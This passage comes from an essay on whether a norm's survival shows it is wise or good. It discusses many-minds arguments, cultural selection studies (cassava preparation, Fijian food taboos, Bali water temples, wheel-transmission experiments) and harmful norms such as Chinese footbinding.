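| Right 60% of the time on average, with a shared blind spot | 80% | 50% |

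The last column assumes that the reformer is right 80 percent of the time and that her errors are independent of the majority's.

Sensible people may copy one another without pressure to conform. In Sunstein's illustration, Adams says that assisted suicide is too dangerous, because doctors may kill patients who have not consented. Barnes knows little about it and accepts her view. Carlton lacks good evidence of his own to contradict two people who agree, so he goes along. A fourth person then faces three who agree. Economists call this an informational cascade. However many people join, their agreement may reflect no more information than Adams started with.

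Vermeule draws from this what he calls the Burkean paradox. Burke advised people to follow tradition because it holds the wisdom of many, but anyone who takes the advice adds no wisdom of their own. If everyone had always taken the advice, the tradition would hold only the judgments of whoever started it. Vermeule compares such followers to people who make withdrawals from a common bank, while those who think for themselves make the deposits. In *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory* (2009) he adds that members of large groups are tempted to leave the thinking to others.

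Traditionalists can reply that cascades are fragile. People stop buying a supposed cold cure once they discover that it does nothing, so a practice that has lasted for centuries probably rests on more than imitation. Sunstein takes this reply seriously but finds it incomplete, since people may keep quiet to protect their reputations, as the men in Riyadh apparently did, and a norm's harm may be hard to see. Still, he allows that even committed traditionalists may abandon practices that are plainly pointless or destructive. On that view, a norm's survival is decent evidence that it does no obvious harm to people who are free to complain, but much weaker evidence about harm that is subtle or that falls on people who can't complain.

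The theorem also requires that everyone answer the same question. A society may keep capital punishment for centuries because some people think it deters murder and others think murderers deserve it, and their combined support does not confirm either belief. Vermeule points out that even judges deciding the same issue come to answer different questions, since the first court asks which rule is best and later courts ask how much weight to give its answer. Villagers who inherit a ban on lending at interest may likewise ask only whether breaking it is worth a quarrel. Circumstances change too, so a judgment that was right for one century may not apply to the next. Vermeule thinks earlier judgments still have some value, but that we cannot add them up as if they were votes on one motion.

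### Whether the living know more than the dead

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, rejected the idea that age makes a tradition wise, because earlier generations had less experience to draw on than we have. He called the supposed wisdom of old times "the wisdom of the cradle", in a line that opens Sunstein's *Burkean minimalism*. The mathematician Blaise Pascal had already made a similar point. In the terms of the theorem, the living may have a higher *p*, because they have seen how earlier decisions turned out.

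One living person would have to be almost never wrong to beat the majority view of 101 independent predecessors who are each right 60 percent of the time. But a critic of tradition is rarely alone. The majority view of eleven independent people who are each right 80 percent of the time will be correct nearly 99 percent of the time, which is slightly better than the 101. Vermeule makes this his main objection to judges who defer to precedent. Burke compared the wisdom of ages with one person's private stock of reason, whereas judges who set a precedent aside can defer to a legislature, which also has many minds. The objection applies even more strongly to a long reflection involving billions of people.

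Ferejohn (2010), however, complains in *The Lure of Large Numbers* that Vermeule and Sunstein both pay too much attention to how groups combine information and too little to whether members have any incentive to gather and share it. Large bodies also leave many decisions to small groups or a few people at the top. A worldwide debate in which most people followed a handful of famous thinkers would have few effective votes, as would a tradition that most people copied.

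One of Vermeule's own points can also support traditionalists. Living people have read many of the same books and had similar schooling, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Vermeule cites a calculation by Krishna Ladha that starts with three people who are each right 80 percent of the time. Adding two who are right only 30 percent of the time can make the group's majority certain to be right, provided that the newcomers tend to be right when the others are wrong. Vermeule used the calculation against judges, who share a profession's outlook, but it also gives a reason to consult the dead, who did not share our fashions, even if they were right less often than we are.

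This defense supports listening to many traditions and gives no special standing to one's own. If societies that had little contact arrived at similar norms, copying explains less of their agreement, so the agreement is better evidence than a norm's long descent within one tradition. Vermeule seems to have moved some way toward this view. In *True and False Humility* (2020), he praises an older legal tradition that weighed the views of many courts across many jurisdictions, whereas the modern approach to precedent can rely entirely on a single court.

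Sunstein thinks the most promising defense of deference is that even mediocre traditions may produce fewer or less serious errors than the people who would replace them. Deference is clearly better if the traditions are very good and the decision-makers very poor at moral reasoning, and worse if the reverse is true. He thinks the assumptions this defense needs are probably false for American courts. Ferejohn reports that Sunstein would have judges defer to settled arrangements between Congress and the president but protect vulnerable minorities even against practices that many people have endorsed. This division makes sense because shared bias is most likely when a majority judges a norm that favors it.

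### Reasons that do not depend on counting

Ferejohn doubts that Burke's position is obviously a many-minds argument, and much of what Burke wrote supports this doubt. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Burke wrote that the science of government requires "even more experience than any person can gain in his whole life". This concerns how hard it is to foresee what a reform will do, which would be a problem even if no one had ever endorsed the existing arrangements. Elsewhere in the *Reflections*, Burke warned that plausible schemes with pleasing beginnings often end badly.

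People know roughly what life under an old norm is like, including its faults, but they can only predict life under a new one. If a bad outcome would be severe and hard to undo, they have reason to prefer the familiar faults. This argument does not assume that anyone judged the norm wisely, so the Burkean paradox does not apply to it. The case for a long reflection likewise rests on caution about irreversible choices.

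*There Is No Such Thing as a Political Conservative*, a philosophy paper, objects that a general fear of unforeseen consequences is only "a very large empirical hunch". Evidence can confirm or refute it, and the paper cites the education of women and freedom of speech as profound changes that turned out well. A socialist or a liberal could also share the hunch without adopting any conservative value. The objection counts against treating the fear as a universal principle, but it still allows a presumption that is stronger for norms that many other norms rely on and weaker for norms that people could easily restore. Not knowing a change's effects is not by itself a reason for or against it, since unforeseen effects can also be good.

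Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, defends tradition without relying on a count of votes. He holds that institutions, from governments to customs, capture a society's historical experience. Because they took shape among people who had needs much like ours and dealt with the same world, their working parts give us reliable information about the consequences of certain ways of acting. To avoid the problem of copying, this account, like Hayek's, needs some process that corrects customs according to their results. Otherwise a custom could pass unchanged through a hundred generations that learned nothing from it.

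People's settled expectations are a reason to keep a tradition even if it contains no hidden wisdom. Once a norm has lasted, people arrange their lives around it. A woman may spend years caring for her husband's parents because custom promises her a share of the house. If the village drops the custom the year before they die, she loses what she worked for, even if the new rule would have been just as good had it been in place from the start. People who see this happen will be slower to rely on the next norm, and some kinds of cooperation need that reliance. Vermeule expressly does not dispute this defense of precedent, because he criticizes only the claim that precedent embodies wisdom.

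The value of settled expectations mostly affects how a change should happen. The village could respect the woman's expectations and still reform by announcing the new rule in advance, or by applying it only to couples who marry after a certain date. Some expectations also deserve less protection than others. Slaveholders had planned their lives around an established institution, and their disappointment was a poor reason to keep it. People rely on bad norms as well as good ones, so their reliance can justify care in changing a norm without giving any reason to think that the norm contains knowledge.

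## How cultural selection can store knowledge in a norm

Several defenses of tradition depend on a process that corrects customs according to their results. Researchers who study cultural evolution have described such a process by applying Darwin's reasoning to everything people learn from one another, including recipes, tools, rituals and norms. Cultural selection occurs when some learned traits spread at the expense of others, either because of their effects or because people prefer to copy them.

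### Variation, copying and success

Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* illustrates this with hunters who use arrows of different lengths, learn from one another, and catch more game with some lengths than with others. If learners copy the hunters who do best, most arrows will eventually be close to the most effective length, even though nobody has compared the lengths systematically. The copying need not be exact, since a boy who averages the lengths of the three best hunters' arrows still inherits what worked for them. New lengths may come from mistakes or from deliberate experiment, so the process can also work when people think about what they are doing.

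When success is easy to see, people tend to copy the successful. When it is hard to see, as in medicine or child care, they often copy people others respect. This saves them the work of judging for themselves, but it can also lead them to buy a product because a celebrity advertises it. Many learners also favor common traits. Vallinder uses the term "conformist transmission" for cases where they adopt the most common trait at a rate higher than its share of the population.

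Suppose each learner asks three villagers at random and does what at least two of them do. If a share *p* of the village follows a custom, the share among the learners will be 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A custom that starts at 60 percent reaches 65 percent in the next round and 97 percent after five. This doesn't depend on the custom's merit, so a harmful custom would spread just as fast, and a better one followed by only 10 percent of villagers would fall below 3 percent in one round. Conformity can preserve a good custom, but people have to compare results to find one.

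Suppose instead that each villager compares experiences once a year with one other villager, chosen at random, and that someone with the worse custom who meets someone with the better one switches with probability *s*. If a share *q* already follows the better custom, the share a year later is *q* + *s* × *q* × (1 − *q*). The better custom takes about 90 years to grow from 1 percent of the village to 99 percent when *s* is 0.1, and about 900 years when *s* is 0.01. The value of *s* depends on how easily people can see the benefit, and it is probably tiny when the harm of the worse custom comes slowly or is easy to blame on something else.

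Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, describe how learners might combine these habits. Children first copy their families, who are close by and want them to do well. Later they change a practice only if people who do it differently are faring better. In a well-adapted village, most people therefore do what their parents did. If everyone did only that, small errors would build up over the generations, but a small fraction of learners who keep comparing practices can keep the village near the best set. This weakens Vermeule's objection that people who follow tradition add no wisdom to it, because most people can follow as long as a few still compare. If the people whom learners admire really have better practices, as this account assumes, a norm can come to hold knowledge that no individual has.

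### Hayek's groups

Hayek's own theory works at a larger scale. *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, 2000) summarizes it from his late books, where he was thinking especially of rules about private property, honesty, contract, trade, competition and privacy. Many of these rules restrain feelings that suited small bands of hunters, such as solidarity with insiders and hostility toward strangers, so people often resent them. People also did not reason their way to the rules, since even now they poorly understand the wider effects. Hayek thought such rules survived because groups that happened to adopt them gained population and wealth relative to groups that did not. On Perote-Peña's reading in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (2025), other groups might then copy the successful groups or lose to them in war.

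One problem for group selection is that what helps a group may not help each member. In a town of honest traders, a lone cheat does very well. If people copy the successful, they will copy him, and the honesty that enriched the town will disappear before the town can outgrow its rivals. Biologists had largely rejected group selection for a similar reason when Hayek was writing, and Caldwell lists this among the standard criticisms of him. Another standard criticism is that group selection fits badly with Hayek's insistence on explaining society through the actions of individuals.

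Biologists' objection to group selection may apply less to culture than to genes. Outsiders who marry into a group bring their genes with them but usually adopt local customs, so groups can remain culturally different for a long time. Neighbors can also punish cheats until cheating is no longer worthwhile. Vallinder points out that punishment can sustain any equally burdensome rule, including one that benefits nobody, so it explains why a norm lasts but not why it is useful. Competition among groups could explain the usefulness, because groups whose norms support cooperation would tend to win wars, attract migrants or raise more children.

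Perote-Peña regards the recent revival of this theory as a vindication of Hayek. That seems right about the logic, since the process Hayek described can happen. It is harder to tell whether honesty and contract actually spread that way, because there are few whole societies to compare, they differ in many ways besides their rules, and they sometimes deliberately copy each other. The best evidence for cultural selection comes instead from practices that mainly affect the person or family who follows them.

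### Cassava and nardoo

Cassava is a starchy root that feeds many people in the tropics, and its bitter varieties release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), which the blog The Scholar's Stage quotes at length, describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare the root. They scrape, grate and wash it to separate the liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid into a drink but leave the rest for two more days before baking it. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

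Following all the customary steps protects a woman better than an ordinary kitchen experiment would. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a shortcut would seem to work. Her family would develop symptoms of chronic poisoning only years later, and by then no one would be likely to suspect the food. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow it cannot easily work out what each step does.

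Cassava's introduction to Africa was a rough test of how hard the technique is to work out. Early in the seventeenth century the Portuguese took the plant to West Africa without the Amazonian way of preparing it. Cassava grows well in poor soil and became a staple across much of the continent, but chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem there. Some African groups developed effective methods, but these are spreading only slowly.

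This history is evidence for the value of inherited practice, but also against relying on it. Farmers who received the plant without the tradition suffered for generations, as Hayek would expect. But in four hundred years, undirected change has only partly solved the problem in Africa, as expected from the arithmetic above when *s* is small. Scientists can also now measure how much cyanide remains after each step, so patient inquiry can recover this particular knowledge.

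In 1860 a party of Europeans crossing the interior of Australia ran out of provisions. Vallinder retells how Aboriginal people gave them bread made from nardoo, a plant that is indigestible and mildly toxic unless prepared properly. The explorers later found the plant, pounded it into flour and baked their own bread, but they had not learned the whole procedure. They grew weaker even as they ate, and some starved.

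### Fijian food taboos

Henrich and Henrich studied villagers on Yasawa Island, Fiji, who depend on reef fish for protein. Some of these fish contain ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic algae and build up in large predators. The toxins can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 percent remembered at least one poisoning, which typically caused a week of acute illness and about a month of lingering symptoms.

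Custom forbids pregnant and breastfeeding women certain foods. In a survey about 17 foods, more than 87 percent of women said that pregnant women must avoid moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, the five toxic animals on the list, although villagers prize eel and turtle. Fewer than 5 percent reported a taboo on any of seven other foods, such as yams and fruit. While breastfeeding, when women need more food, most dropped the taboo on turtle and only a slim majority kept the one on shark.

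To see whether the taboos reduced illness, Henrich and Henrich interviewed 75 women about 269 pregnancies. A woman's chance of fish poisoning was 4.3 percent a year during pregnancy and 2.7 percent during breastfeeding, compared with 7 percent at other times. The paper's headline figure of a 30 percent reduction during pregnancy covers only the last 28 weeks, when the rate was nearly 5 percent. In the early months, many women find the smell of all fish disgusting and would avoid it without any taboo.

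The researchers concede that these rates do not prove the taboos caused the difference. Nearly every woman observes the taboos, so there was no group of rule-breakers to compare, and pregnancy may change behavior in other ways. The figures also rely on memory. However, breastfeeding women had the fewest poisonings, even though they reported craving fish and needed more calories. The close match between the forbidden animals and the dangerous ones is perhaps the stronger evidence.

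When researchers asked 44 women how they learned the taboos, fewer than 5 percent mentioned direct experience. Most named mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, but almost a quarter named a *yalewa vuku*, a "wise woman" whom villagers respect for her knowledge of medicine and birth. The theory predicts roughly this mixture of sources when most people already follow good practices. When asked why they avoided the fish, many women didn't know or said it was custom. Others said that shark would give the baby rough skin and moray eel would give it smelly joints.

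Cultural selection can preserve mistakes in the same way. About a fifth of the women avoided pork, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who had received incomplete instruction extended the taboo on moray eels to freshwater eels. Elsewhere, mistaken taboos can dominate. According to *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024*, women in many parts of Asia and Africa traditionally give up milk, eggs, nuts or fruit during pregnancy, which leads to undernourishment.

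A closer parallel comes from Colombia, where pregnant Sikuani women mainly avoid large, carnivorous or sharp-toothed fish for fear of water spirits. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* suggests that such fish accumulate more heavy metals and pesticides. If the pattern is adaptive, two distant societies reached a similar rule for different and equally mistaken reasons. But pesticides are recent, so they can hardly explain an old taboo. Estimating fairly how often taboos protect people would require a random sample of taboos. Henrich and Henrich instead started where they already suspected a poison. The Scholar's Stage argues more generally that some customs may be accretions that serve no purpose, and that we have no way of telling which.

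Henrich also suggests that some practices work only while people misunderstand them. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a hunter does best by being unpredictable, and the cracks probably made the choice random. Hunters who stopped believing in the bones might have gone back to their favorite spots and found no caribou. If this is right, explaining a custom could destroy its benefit. But Henrich gives no evidence that hunters who used the bones caught more, and a hunter who understood the value of choosing at random could have thrown dice instead.

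### Better wheels without better theories

Field cases like these leave it unclear how much people once understood. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) therefore studied cultural transmission in a laboratory in Lille, France. They gave students a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to position the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five, with five attempts each. All but the first student in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the speeds they had achieved.

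The wheels' average speed rose from about 124 meters an hour on the first students' final attempts to about 146 on the fifth students'. The maximum possible was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got about 4.6 right and the fifth about 4.5, so understanding, as measured by this test, did not improve along with the wheels.

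In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels did no better. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and how high the wheel's center of mass is at the start. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory that covered only one factor tended to explore only designs that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory. An explicit reason can narrow a search as well as guide it, which should concern anyone who expects a convened reflection to improve on custom by writing down what custom is for.

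Other researchers doubted the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a member of the team that repeated the experiment in Lyon, explains that the Lille students could answer "no difference", which was never correct. Students who guessed among the three options would have lost marks for no good reason. The Lyon team removed that answer, wrote longer tests, and found that understanding increased along with speed.

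In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheels again got faster, and the written theories improved over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the prediction test were associated with neither. The researchers concluded that the Lille test had measured the wrong skill, since participants had practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

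*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) also supports a larger role for reasoning, which can help learners reconstruct a good solution that blind copying would lose. So the first result holds only in part. Designs can improve faster than people's ability to explain them, but people in these experiments were thinking about what they copied, and some of their understanding grew too. For the argument about values, this means that evolved and reasoned knowledge are less distinct than Hayek claimed.

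All three experiments gave each learner a number after every trial, and few customs provide such clear feedback. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also argues that people who copy a technique without learning the reasons for it may be stuck when circumstances change, because they cannot tell which parts to adjust.

### The water temples of Bali

In Bali, rice farmers flood terraced fields with water that runs downhill from one community's land to the next. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a *subak*, and the subaks have long coordinated their planting through a network of water temples with a ritual calendar. In the 1970s Indonesian officials promoted the Green Revolution, the international effort to raise harvests with new seeds, fertilizer and pesticides. They urged Balinese farmers to plant as often as possible and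 ignore the temple calendar. Water shortages and severe pest outbreaks followed, and many farmers lost crops.

In 1993, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing, who had studied the temples, and the ecologist James Kremer published a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers. If all the subaks plant at once, there isn't enough water, but if each plants on its own schedule, insects and rats move from harvested fields to ripening ones in neighboring subaks. Neighbors can starve the pests by leaving their fields fallow together, but only over a wide enough area. In the simulations, harvests were best when subaks coordinated in groups of intermediate size, much like those the temples had organized.

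Lansing and Kremer then started each simulated subak with a random schedule and let it copy, year after year, whichever neighbor had the best harvest. Coordinated groups resembling the temple network soon appeared, and harvests rose. In the model, copying successful neighbors was therefore enough to produce the arrangement without a designer. This does not establish how the real network arose. Balinese farmers also met, bargained and agreed on schedules at the temples. Many knew that fallow fields keep pests down, so officials could have learned some of what they needed by asking them.

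Bali is the case most relevant to the dispute about convened reflection. The argument's third premise is that inquiry would miss much of what a norm contains, yet in Bali two researchers with a computer recovered a good part of it. But they did so after the harvests had failed, which showed them what needed explaining. They could also compare their results with temples that still stood and farmers who remembered the schedule. Planners listing the functions of Balinese institutions in 1970 might not have recognized that a temple festival helped control pests. And where a norm has vanished completely, later researchers may not know that there is anything to reconstruct.

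### Which moral norms get this kind of feedback

All these successes concern food, where a bad practice shows up as illness or a lost crop. The people who follow the practice bear the harm themselves, and some of their neighbors do things differently, so learners can compare the results. Moral norms have been through a similar process only to the extent that they share these features.

The case that cultural selection stores knowledge in norms is strongest for norms whose effects a community feels within a season or a few years. Commercial honesty is a fairly good example, because a merchant who cheats soon loses customers, and traders can see which towns enforce contracts and take their business there. Other examples are sharing meat after a hunt, taking turns with water and limiting revenge.

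Feedback on norms about raising children is slower and less clear. Parents see how their children turn out only after twenty years, and they cannot easily separate the effects of strictness from those of luck or money. Feedback on harsh criminal punishment is even worse, because crime rises and falls for many reasons, and a town that hangs thieves can rarely tell what would have happened if it had fined them.

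Selection can hardly respond to the harm that some other norms do. Slavery hurt the enslaved, whom nobody took as models of success, while the owner's wealth made him someone to imitate. A cruel farming method hurts animals, and exhausting the soil may harm people not yet born. Some food rules may work like this too. According to *Food taboos*, some peoples of Papua New Guinea forbid women fresh meat and certain fruits, and while many of the region's taboos guard against real or imagined dangers to health, others protect some people's exclusive rights to a food. A norm that spreads in this way may be good or bad, but selection has not tested it against its effects on those it harms.

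Feedback is weakest for values that define success itself. Learners can find out which arrows kill more deer because hunters already want deer, but a monk and a merchant would use different standards to judge whether a life of prayer is better than a life of trade. If most people admire wealth, they will copy the merchant, and his values will spread along with his bookkeeping methods.

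## Does survival show that a norm is good?

In *The Fatal Conceit*, his last book, Hayek wrote that the results of cultural selection are not necessarily good, any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted so long. He added that evolved rules do not always help their followers survive, partly because rulers have so often interfered by force. But he put the burden of proof on reformers, and claimed that discarding the traditions behind the market order, such as private property and contract, would doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death. So he gave survival some weight as evidence that a norm is good, but did not settle how much.

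Anyone who concludes that a norm is good because it has lasted makes three inferences at once:

1. The norm survived, so it was useful to something.
2. It was useful, so it served the people who lived under it.
3. It served them, so it is right.

The claims that a norm has survived, that it benefits the people who live under it, and that it is good each need their own support. A bridge toll may last for three hundred years because it enriches the lord who collects it, while travelers get nothing in return. A rule that strangers may not drink from the village well may serve every villager during a drought and still be wrong if strangers die of thirst.

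The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe five ways harmful norms arise and last. They write from a liberal standpoint and take for granted that some old prohibitions, such as those on interracial marriage and premarital sex, had no sound justification. A conservative would dispute some of their examples, but these processes could sustain harmful norms regardless of which norms we think are harmful.

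### Norms that last without being useful

One way a bad norm can survive is through careless copying. People who imitate those they respect will pick up some of their mistakes. Buchanan and Powell give the example of celebrities who oppose childhood vaccination. Parents who copy them may never discover the error, because it is hard to trace an illness to its cause.

Other norms were useful once but no longer suit the conditions people live in. In lawless herding country, a man's reputation for answering every insult with violence probably deterred thieves. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell trace the code of honor in the American South to the herders who settled it. Southerners are still more likely than northerners to respond violently to insults, although they now have police and courts to deal with theft. Buchanan and Powell point out that calling a norm an adaptation is a claim about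 its past, not its present effects.

A norm can also last because whoever drops it first would be worse off. Chinese footbinding is the best-documented example. When a girl was about six to eight, adults bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night until it was about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died.

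In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that footbinding began as a way to keep an emperor's many consorts from escaping or taking lovers. Families who hoped to marry their daughters upward copied it, and the families below them followed. By 1835, between half and four-fifths of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. An ordinary man with one wife gained almost nothing from this, and it harmed them both by damaging her health and her capacity to work. But parents who left their daughter's feet alone would have ruined her chances of a proper marriage.

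Mackie explains the trap with a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling, which shows how the value of each choice to one family depends on what other families do. Suppose binding is worth 2*x* to a family and not binding is worth 10*x* − 4, where *x* is the share of other families who leave their daughters' feet unbound. Both choices become more valuable as *x* rises, binding because it gives a daughter an edge over more of her rivals, and not binding because more families will accept an unbound bride. The numbers are arbitrary, but the lines have the same shape as Mackie's.

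| Share of other families who leave feet unbound | Value of binding | Value of not binding | Value of binding after a campaign | Value of not binding after a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| 25% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

If all the other families bind, a family gets 0 by binding and −4 by not binding, so it binds. If none of the others bind, it gets 2 by binding and 6 by not binding, so it doesn't bind. Every family would prefer that none of them bind, but no family can bring this about alone. As long as fewer than half of the families have stopped binding, each one does better to bind, and the custom recovers.

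An anonymous survey like the one in Riyadh would not have freed these families. The Saudi men underestimated how many others agreed with them, whereas Chinese parents could have known that every neighbor hated footbinding and still have had good reason to continue. Mackie cites a missionary's report from 1865 that some Chinese thought the practice useless but felt obliged to conform for the sake of marriage. Many Chinese also thought that footbinding was good for a woman's health and fertility, and parents could check this only by risking a daughter's future. Mackie calls a belief a trap when people think that testing it would do too much harm.

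Imperial edicts against footbinding failed in 1665 and 1847. From 1874 missionaries, and later Chinese reformers, founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons meant there were men for the unbound daughters to marry. In the example, if 40 percent of families pledge together, they do as well as they did when everyone bound. Each family would still gain a little by binding secretly, but breaking a public pledge would damage its honor.

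The reformers also taught that women elsewhere did not bind their feet, and they publicized the advantages of natural feet. Suppose this lowers the value of binding by 1 and raises the value of not binding by 1. The share of families that must pledge not to bind before the two choices are equally good then falls from 50 percent to 25 percent. The 40 percent who have already pledged exceed that share, so everyone else has reason to follow. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 percent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919.

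Mackie acknowledges a rival explanation from the anthropologist Hill Gates. The women Gates surveyed almost never recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding. She found that the custom was most common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making cloth at home, and she thinks it declined when factory goods replaced what they made. Mackie replies that the anti-footbinding societies may have influenced rural families indirectly, and that parents openly weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against their need for her labor. If Gates is right, the pledges mattered less than Mackie thought, though the marriage market can still explain why parents who disliked the custom kept to it.

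Later evidence from Africa favors Mackie's account. He had argued that female genital cutting persists for the same reason as footbinding. In 1998, he learned that Senegalese villagers who had never heard of his theory had used public pledges to give up cutting. The method worked in Malicounda, and nearby villages devised their own pledges after deliberating.

The end of footbinding in China partly supports Hayek's followers, since voluntary associations succeeded where an emperor's decrees had failed. But the practice had lasted about a thousand years, and families escaped it by organizing to end it.

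### Useful to whom

Other norms last because they are useful to a few people with the means to protect them. Buchanan and Powell compare a society to a body, in which cells sometimes multiply in ways that harm the whole. The immune system attacks many of these cells, but societies have had much weaker defenses against groups that enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. Buchanan and Powell think the rule of law and constitutional democracy were invented recently as defenses against such groups. Their example of a norm that serves an elite is the criminal justice system in many former colonies. Colonial rulers designed it to protect themselves and their allies from the population. After independence, the new elites often kept it because it served them just as well.

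Hayek expected competition among groups to favor better rules over time. The economist Viktor Vanberg objected in 1986 that nothing ensures that selection favors rules good for the group. A norm can spread because of what it does for the people who adopt or enforce it, as when others copy a successful cheat. It may eventually bring the group down, but that could take centuries, and rival groups may have norms that are just as bad. Carl Menger, who founded Hayek's Austrian school of economics, had similar doubts. Barry reports that Menger judged a law by its usefulness, not its origin, and thought that unplanned common law had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often improved it.

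Models of cultural selection usually assume that learners choose whom to copy. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, thinks this assumption fails for morals, because a ruler can force a practice on a whole population regardless of whom people would have copied. In his view, the norms that prevail depend largely on the balance of power among factions, although norms that frustrate many people are less stable because people resist them. He does not extend the objection beyond morality, so it does not affect most of the evidence about arrows and food preparation.

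Cofnas thinks that power can serve the common good. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that majority coalitions controlled human bands from at least the early Middle Paleolithic, hundreds of thousands of years ago, and deliberately steered norms toward their common interests. This is hard to check because these people left no records. If he is right, some very old norms probably did serve most of the people who lived under them. But those people had designed the norms to do so, so this is a poor reason to leave values undesigned.

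### Serving its people and still being wrong

Even a norm that serves everyone who lives under it may be wrong. Buchanan and Powell argue that in much of human prehistory, groups did well by treating their own members generously and distrusting strangers, who might bring raids or disease. A group could prosper because it denied strangers any moral standing. This would explain why the norm spread, but it would not justify it. Buchanan and Powell conclude that wrong norms are often adaptive and that right ones are often not.

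A norm that "served" a group may not have made its members' lives better. Hayek thought that selection favored rules that let groups support more people. *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013), a blog post on *The Fatal Conceit*, quotes him as seeing no reason to suppose that this had "much if anything to do with the production of happiness". He also wrote that evolution "cannot be just". A norm that pressed every woman to have ten children might help a group outgrow its neighbors and still leave most of its women worse off.

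To conclude that a norm is right because it served people, we need a moral premise, for instance that a rule is right if it benefits those who follow it and harms nobody else. That premise is plausible, but we cannot derive it from the history of selection. *Evolution or Moral Realism?*, a review of Hayek's book, criticizes him for never discussing the possibility that some moral judgments, such as that slavery is wrong, are simply true. If some are, a defender of tradition has to explain why selection would lead people toward them.

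Cofnas describes one way norms could have come to match moral truths. Early humans might have discovered these truths by reasoning and enforced rules based on them, so that their descendants grew up with sound norms and even evolved sound moral instincts. He thinks this probably did not happen, and he rejects the idea that moral truths exist independently of anyone's point of view. If he is right, the age of a norm cannot show that it matches such truths, and a long reflection could not discover them either.

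### Whether persistence is any evidence

Buchanan and Powell conclude that a norm's persistence is not "even prima facie evidence" that it has a good function. In their view, persistence alone gives us no reason to think it does, not even one that other evidence could outweigh.

The survival of a norm is evidence that it is useful if useful norms survive more often than harmful ones. Similarly, a smoke alarm is good evidence of fire even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off. A list of the ways in which harmful norms survive does not show that they survive as often as useful ones, so it is not enough to show that survival is no evidence of usefulness for norms in general.

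Suppose that half of all new norms are good, and that 60 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the harmful ones last for a century. Of the norms still in force after a century, 60 percent will be good. If the survival rates stay the same, the proportion rises to 77 percent after three centuries, so a norm's age is evidence in its favor.

Suppose instead that the 40 percent of harmful norms that last a century are all traps like footbinding and never disappear, while good norms keep disappearing at the old rate as circumstances change. After three centuries, only 35 percent of the surviving norms would be good, so great age would be a reason for suspicion. To find out which case is closer to the truth, we would need records of the norms people abandoned as well as those they kept, and we have few such records.

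Buchanan and Powell's account also supports the milder conclusion that a reformer who finds no function in a norm cannot be sure it has none. They accept that cultural selection produces useful adaptations, and they give examples of norms whose use is hard to see. The biblical ban on simmering a young goat in its mother's milk may have kept Israelites from joining a ritual of the rival Canaanite religion. Other rules that look pointless may work like parade-ground drill, which teaches soldiers to obey orders that do matter. They even allow that a stigma against unmarried mothers could do women more good than harm in an unjust society that gives such mothers no support.

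Buchanan and Powell are more persuasive against a claim that conservatives often add, that a society's norms are so closely connected that removing one may cause the rest to break down. Selection can improve a norm only if the norm can change without destroying those around it, so someone who believes that selection has carefully adjusted our morals cannot also believe that changing any one of them would destroy the rest. But norms can be moderately connected and still be improved by selection. Buchanan and Powell themselves rely on such connections when they say that some harmful norms last because so many others depend on them. It would make sense to be more careful with those norms than with the rest.

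They recommend changing norms in stages, so that people can see whether the predicted harm occurs. A country might first allow physician-assisted suicide only under narrow conditions, for example, or some jurisdictions might permit same-sex marriage before others. The philosophers note that opponents of interracial marriage predicted social chaos that never came. They also recognize that abandoning a moral norm can be disastrous, and cite the many ordinary Germans who, under Nazi ideology, came to accept treating Jews in ways they would once have thought it wrong to treat anyone.

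### A weak filter and its rivals

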